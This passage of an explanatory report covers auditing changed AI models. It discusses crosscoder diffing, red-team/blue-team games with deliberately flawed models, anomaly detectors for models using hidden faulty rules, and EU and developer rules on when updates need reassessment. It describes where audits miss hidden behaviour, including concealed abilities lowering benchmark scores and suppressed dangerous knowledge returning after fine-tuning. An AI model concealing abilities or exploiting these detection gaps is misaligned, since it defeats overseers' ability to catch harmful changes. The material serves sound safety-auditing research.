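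Crosscoders provided weak evidence in two of the rounds with language models and none in a third. Well-chosen prompts worked better. In one round, a model had learned to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint, the blue team asked this model and its twin for stories about people with cancer, and the flawed model wrote more happy endings. The flawed model also had fine-tuning modules that its twin lacked, so inspecting the architecture revealed a difference before the team had found any bad advice. Balappanawar and colleagues acknowledge that this was an unintended flaw in the setup.

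In another round, the red team tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. Standard benchmarks showed nothing useful. With a strong hint, the blue team found the gap by comparing how well the two models predicted book titles. Internal comparisons may still help in such cases, but here knowing which subject to ask about helped more.

### How a comparison tool can create a difference

Crosscoders can also raise false alarms. Many versions add a penalty during training so that they use few features at once. For an active feature, the penalty is proportional to

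$$\|d_i^{\text{original}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{changed}}\|.$$

Suppose both models use the same feature with strength 1. The penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or two separate features, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the correct description, which is the shared feature, and an auditor who sees two separate features will think that each model has a feature the other lacks.

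If the penalty is applied to the joint length, $\sqrt{\|d_i^{\text{original}}\|^2 + \|d_i^{\text{changed}}\|^2}$, it is only about 1.41 for the shared description but still 2 for the two separate features. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which this change made the exclusive features disappear. They conclude that some apparent differences between models come partly from how the crosscoder is trained.

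The penalty can also make a feature that both models use look exclusive to the model that uses it more strongly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the changed model and 0.2 in the original. If the crosscoder minimises squared error plus 0.4 times the length, the best length for a true strength $s$ is $s - 0.2$, or zero if that would be negative. The changed model's direction therefore gets a length of 0.8 and the original's gets zero, so $R_i$ is 1, as if the original did not use the feature. Kassem and colleagues limit how many features can be active instead of using this kind of penalty.

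A crosscoder can also miss real differences between models, and reducing these misses may produce more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model so that real differences don't compete with shared features. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their version found more of these 102 than older crosscoders did, but usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive. They consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

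Reserved features are exclusive by construction in this design, so the label alone does not prove anything about the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check some features separately. They train a simple map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer a feature, and test whether steering with that feature has the same effect in both models.

Subtracting activations directly has a different weakness. As the first section explained, an engineer can rotate a transformer's activations without changing any output. The two models' activations would then differ greatly at nearly every position, even though the change is inert. Diff Mining would find nothing, because the logits would be the same. Ordinary fine-tuning does not usually rotate all the activations, but an auditor who receives a model from a stranger cannot assume that only ordinary fine-tuning was used.

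A feature may mean little even if its description is convincing. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which people looked for patterns in sentences that strongly activated a particular part of BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of cases, compared with 82% when the sentences were selected using random directions in the activations and 14% when the sentences were chosen at random. An auditor can easily find a theme in a direction that has no special role in the model, so steering is a useful further test.

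### Different explanations from different random seeds

Some differences come from chance in training. In *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), published by the Bank of England, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues trained neural networks to predict credit card defaults and stock returns. Some networks differed in design, while others differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details such as the starting weights.

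The researchers used SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to each network's predictions. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The networks made similar predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed, even when only the random seed had changed. Simpler models with a transparent structure were about as accurate and had stable explanations.

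Suppose a bank retrains its lending model with a new random seed. Both models reject the same applicant, but the main reason appears to change from income to existing debt. This does not prove that the new model is worse, or even that its mechanism is different. Kumar and colleagues point out that the instability could come from the explanation method as well as from the network. They also warn that a developer could choose whichever explanation is most likely to win internal approval.

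Tools for finding features in language models depend on the seed too. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two lists of 3,072 features on the same model, changing only the seed. About 94% of the features on the first list had a close match on the second. Someone who didn't know that both lists came from one model might take the roughly 180 unmatched features for differences between two models.

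The Evil Twin image classifiers were even harder to compare because they had been trained from scratch. With its first crosscoder, the blue team found almost no relationship between the directions in the two networks. A lightly fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its original because most of its internal directions stay the same.

### Detecting an unusual process behind a normal answer

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors trained on trusted inputs could flag unusual processing in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned a name from another, such as Bob.

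The basic detectors trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to identify the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names they hadn't seen. One measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average activation on trusted questions,

$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)},$$

where $h$ is the new activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. This takes normal variation into account. A shift of 5 is unremarkable in a direction where activations typically vary by 10, but striking where they typically vary by 1.

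The researchers report the AUROC, the chance that a random Bob-like case gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The averages below cover all the detectors they tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
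| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but average performance on some other tasks was no better than guessing. In the population task, the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and always "false" for her hard ones. This imbalance may have confused the detectors.

For an audit, the most relevant questions are those on which Alice and Bob give the same answer. Mistral's strongest detector, which could also learn from unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.93 when the answers matched and 0.96 when they differed. So it could often detect the faulty rule of thumb even when the rule gave the right answer. But it may have reacted partly to the names. Johnston and colleagues found that detection generally became harder when they used many names instead of two.

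EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, developed its methods on Mistral and then checked them on Llama, which it had held back. According to its update, all the methods performed poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. On some of these tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no anomaly to find. On others it had, but the detectors still did badly. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the group's methods would not reliably detect, and it made the work a lower priority.

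Adding more detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with those of two other activation-based detectors. Methods that estimated how parts of the network influenced the answer were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

### What output comparisons find

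To be worth the effort, internal methods should find something that a good comparison of outputs misses. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing differences between models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model reads each pair of replies, lists the differences and summarises the recurring ones. The second passes the replies through a separate "reader" model and looks for features that occur more often in one model's replies.

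The two methods were about equally good at finding patterns that held on 500 new prompts. The language model usually gave more general descriptions, such as "harmful advice", while features tended to pick out specific words or symbols. The features came from the reader model's activations, so both methods used only text from the models under study, and the result does not compare outputs with mechanisms.

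Both methods detected that a test model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful suggestions. This pattern appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs of replies, but it identified the right model every time. The language model also detected that the changed model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

Neither method detected that another test model, based on Gemma 2 9B, had learned to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

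In 2026, Google DeepMind tried a more active approach with "diffing agents", which write their own prompts, compare the replies and test their guesses on new prompts. Each agent has up to ten rounds to find a difference, and may conclude that there is none. In one test, a model changed its behaviour only when a prompt met a certain condition. The agents were better at spotting the new behaviour than at working out the condition. One found that a model indented code differently but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

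Comparing two models worked better than examining the changed model alone when the difference was subtle. But the agents also failed to find Gemma's assumption about women. They reported instead that the changed model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI. The reports that the team checked seemed to describe real side effects of the fine-tuning. A method that reliably distinguishes test models from their originals may therefore be detecting such side effects rather than the intended quirk.

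### What a warning is worth

Suppose one change in 100 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. If $r$ is its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless changes that it flags, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times r}.$$

Among 10,000 changes, 100 are harmful:

| False-alarm rate | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Chance that a flagged change is harmful |
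|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30% to 1% would help far more than catching every harmful change instead of 90% of them. At a 30% false-alarm rate, even if every harmful change were caught, the chance that a flagged change is harmful would still be about 3%.

The share of models that are flawed matters as much. In the Evil Twin game it was half, so the detector with 30% false alarms would be right for 75% of the models it flagged. The same detector would be nearly useless to a company whose changes are almost all harmless.

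The studies report catch rates, but mostly for narrow test models and under a lenient definition of a catch. Minder and colleagues' agent found the topic of 91% of the models it examined, and Kassem and colleagues found a relevant feature in all ten of theirs. None of the studies discussed here estimates what share of real changes is harmful.

The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from comparisons of identical models. Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found that every relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either copy. Google DeepMind describes its agents' false-alarm rate on identical models as low. But an identical copy is the easiest harmless change to recognise, and none of these studies reports how often its method flags a harmless fine-tune.

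Kassem and colleagues list "false positive" rates of 0% for their method and 40 to 60% for older crosscoders. These figures give the share of test models in which a method failed to find a relevant feature, so they are miss rates and cannot be used for $r$.

The AUROC scores for quirky models give a rough estimate of false-alarm rates, although those detectors flag inputs rather than changes to a model. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width. If set to catch 90% of anomalous inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94, the overall average for the best Mistral detector, would also flag about 19% of normal ones. The same method on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.79, would flag about 55%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching 90% of anomalous inputs would require an AUROC of about 0.995.

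The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an alarm. When Google DeepMind ran its agents 50 times on pairs of Gemini models, it got nearly 50 findings per pair. The findings it highlighted included a habit of naming characters "Elias Thorne" and a preference for a particular way of computing Fibonacci numbers. If every difference counted as a warning, almost every major update would trigger one. Most of these differences clearly couldn't hurt anyone, so an auditor has to judge which ones could.

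A developer could measure the detector's false-alarm rate on its own model by fine-tuning the original many times on data it has checked, then running the detector on each result. The data should be as varied as in its real updates, since narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. About 300 harmless fine-tunes without an alarm would show that the rate is at most 1%, by the formula for clean tests, while 30 would show only that it is below 10%.

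Such a test requires a lot of resources, but the bank can already use what it knows about its training data. If Diff Mining returns "overdraft" and "branch" after fine-tuning on customer-service examples, the engineer should expect that result and learns little from it about harm. If it returns the name of an investment product that appears nowhere in those examples, she should ask both chatbots about that product before the bank releases the changed one.

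## How do rules and developers decide that a changed model needs no new assessment?

The bank can decide for itself how long to investigate its chatbot, but companies that build the most advanced models are subject to written rules, some of which they wrote themselves, about when a changed model needs another safety assessment. Each rule in effect defines which changes count as inert.

The most detailed one is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, models that can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which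 has released the weights of many of its models, is not on the Commission's list of signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's page for the Code mentioned no amendments.

The safety chapter covers what the AI Act calls systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The chapter's chairs assumed that it would apply to only about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

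### What the Code waives

A company that signs the chapter agrees to assess a model's systemic risks before releasing it. The company must assess them again if something materially weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable, such as further training that changes what the model can do. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

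The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier one:

| Duty | When the company may skip it |
|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model has the status for the risk in question |
| Send the EU's AI Office an updated report every six months | The model has the status for every risk the company has identified |
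| Publish a summary of the report on the model | The model has the status |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | All of the company's models have the status |

The company still has to run its own evaluations, and its report to the AI Office must justify the comparison. The status mainly spares the company outside scrutiny.

A model gets the status separately for each risk. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. If an update makes a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities but leaves its knowledge of biology unchanged, the company would need outside evaluators for the cyber risk but perhaps not for the biological one. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company would still have to send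 the AI Office a report every six months.

### Which earlier model counts as safe

The changed model has to match a "safe reference model", which will often be the original. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the PDF version of the chapter, a model can serve as a reference for a given risk if:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report;
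- the company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards; and
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A model from before July 2025 can therefore be a reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. Under the Code, a company also counts as knowing enough about any model it developed itself, even if nobody there has studied the model's internals.

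Small changes can add up over a series of updates. Suppose a company treats one point on a benchmark as negligible and releases eight versions, each scoring one point higher than the last. If it compares each version with the one before, all eight pass, even though the last scores eight points above the original. If it compares each version with the original, the second fails because it scores two points higher. The Code doesn't specify which reference a company must use, but a version can become a reference only after its own full assessment.

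A model can also stop qualifying as a reference, for example because a new test reveals a dangerous ability. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped for the changed model. The Code doesn't require the company to withdraw the changed model in the meantime. But if the reference stopped qualifying because it was involved in a serious incident, the company may have to act sooner, since an incident with a similar model is one of the Code's grounds for updating a report.

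### Three conditions for the changed model

Once a company has a reference, the changed model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different scenario in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. On light, up-to-date benchmarks, the changed model scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may ignore a small gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
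3. The company knows of no difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. Relevant differences include architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances, such as access to tools.

The benchmark condition covers only behaviour and compares only total scores, so it cannot detect a change that makes some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right. A lower score always passes, even if the model got it by concealing an ability.

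A changed model can also pass because the test is noisy. Suppose the original model answers 30% of 200 questions about dangerous biology correctly and the changed model answers 35%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so the company could dismiss the 5-point rise as chance. But the data are compatible with a true rise of almost 13 points.

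The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. An equivalence test would be a natural way to apply this requirement. Even if both models scored exactly 30%, a company would need about 1,300 questions to rule out a rise of three percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Differences that nobody looked for

The condition on known differences covers "relevant architectural details" as well as behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's web edition lists only capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations, so someone who relied on it could conclude that a change in architecture matters only if it affects one of those.

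Under either wording, a difference counts only if the company knows about it. Suppose two companies make the same change to the same model. One compares the models' activations, finds an unexplained new feature that responds to malware, and then has to judge whether the feature could foreseeably raise the cyber risk. The other runs only the benchmarks, finds nothing and claims the status for an equally dangerous model, so the rule gives companies a reason not to look for such differences.

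If a stricter rule denied companies the status over any unexplained difference, few updates would qualify. Internal comparisons can flag harmless differences, and researchers have barely measured how often they do so for ordinary updates.

The Code also contains some protection against deliberate ignorance. The full assessment must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the safety margin must account for missing information about the reference model. Because the company must justify its claim, the AI Office could ask which comparisons it made. A company's statement that it knows of no relevant difference is much stronger evidence if the company lists its methods and shows that they have detected similar changes in trials.

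### A suppressed ability that comes back

Suppose that in early 2025 a company released an open-weight model that contained little knowledge of biological weapons. The company then trained the model further on scientific papers, noticed that it had learned dangerous material, and suppressed this knowledge with an unlearning method. The original and the changed model both score 30% on a biology benchmark. After brief fine-tuning on relevant documents, the original scores 33% and the changed model scores 70%.

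The changed model meets the benchmark condition as released, but it shouldn't get the status, because the company knows that it taught the model dangerous material and then suppressed what the model learned. Published experiments have shown that suppressed abilities can return after brief training, so the company could hardly call their return unforeseeable.

Suppose the company never noticed the dangerous material, and its routine safety training happened to hide it. The company knows of no relevant difference, so the same model could qualify on a literal reading.

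Other parts of the Code support a stricter reading. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and how a company releases its model among the potential sources of systemic risk. The company must consider such sources when it identifies risks, and it must identify risks before it can say that it foresees no new scenario.

The benchmarks must also follow the Code's rules for model evaluations. In a full assessment, those rules require testers to be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and they mention fine-tuning as one technique. On this reading, a company that releases the weights should compare 33% with 70%, and the changed model fails.

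This standard may not apply to light benchmarks. The Code's detailed testing rules don't apply to the lighter evaluations that companies run during a model's life, and the test for similar safety doesn't mention further training. The recitals favour interpreting the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, so the stricter reading, that the standard does apply, seems better. Still, the Code would be clearer if it explicitly required companies to repeat the benchmarks after fine-tuning any model whose weights will be public.

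### The threat model as a legal test

The same change may qualify for one release and not for another, because outsiders can restore a suppressed ability much more easily once the weights are public. The condition on scenarios therefore makes the threat model part of a legal test. The Code's term for threat modelling is "systemic risk modelling". According to its glossary, people often use the two terms to mean the same thing, but "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

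The Code's provisions on outside attackers, such as people trying to steal a model's weights, describe one kind of attacker in detail. This is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They have extensive attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The test for similar safety gives no such figures, so companies can choose how much further training to consider.

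They could use the same adversary to decide how much to test. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attacks took about 34 processor-hours, which would cost roughly €100 at an assumed price of €3 an hour. With €10,000, or 1% of the Code's €1 million, an attacker could repeat such an attack 100 times with different data and settings. A company that tries one short fine-tune before publishing the weights has tested much less than a plausible attacker could do.

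### Compute as a trigger

The Code's duties fall on the company that provides a model, and a business that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't become its provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which complement the Code, set an indicative threshold. A business that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

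Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning takes about as much compute per token as the original training did, a modification would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of biology text, which would be about 0.003% of the original training, or roughly 1/11,000 of the amount needed.

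Compute is easy to calculate in advance, and a regulator can check it without understanding the model. Under a rule based on compute, a company also gains no advantage by avoiding looking for problems. But compute is a poor measure of what a change does. Training on a few million tokens can restore a suppressed ability, and training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text might add no dangerous ability.

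The Code's chairs raise a similar concern about the AI Act's presumption that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed this threshold within a few years, although the Act's definition of systemic risk concerns only the most advanced models.

The bank will almost certainly stay below the threshold for modified models, so the Commission would not treat it as the provider of a new general-purpose model, however the fine-tuning changed its chatbot.

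### Triggers that developers set themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. It also treats some changes as inert by default. If a model is below the "High" capability level, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, quantizes or distils from it (by training another model to imitate it) ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capabilities have increased significantly.

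That presumption depends on the original assessment. If the tests missed a suppressed ability in a model below the "High" level, fine-tuning could restore the ability, and no one would have had a reason to check for it.

Under the same framework, a model may need a new assessment even if its weights stay the same, for example when OpenAI releases the weights, lets customers fine-tune the model or adds significant new features. Testers should also match the access an attacker will have, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. The framework is clearer on this point than the Code's test, and following it would probably expose the ability in the biology example.

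In May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

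OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model is similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if its capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code's exception for unchanged models also requires their propensities and affordances to be the same. Under its own wording, OpenAI could skip the update for a model that had become more inclined to deceive people but no more capable.

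OpenAI promises an update whenever something materially undermines its case for accepting the risks. That should cover a serious increase in deception, if the company detects it. The document is a public summary, and the full version may follow the Code more closely.

Anthropic used to rely more on fixed intervals between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval from three months to six in October 2024, partly to avoid rushed testing. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Fixed intervals can catch gradual changes because a test takes place even if no single update seems large enough to require one.

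The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective 8 July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model it uses only internally requires this analysis if it poses a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research.

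A Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before its publication. A changed model released just after that date could therefore go almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable. An update that weakened a public model's safeguards without improving its abilities would not trigger a separate analysis. Anthropic also publishes system cards with test results for new models, so the public may still have some information in the meantime.

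On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this. Such a rule would make further training itself a reason for a new assessment, before there is a finished model to compare and even if the model's benchmark scores had not changed.
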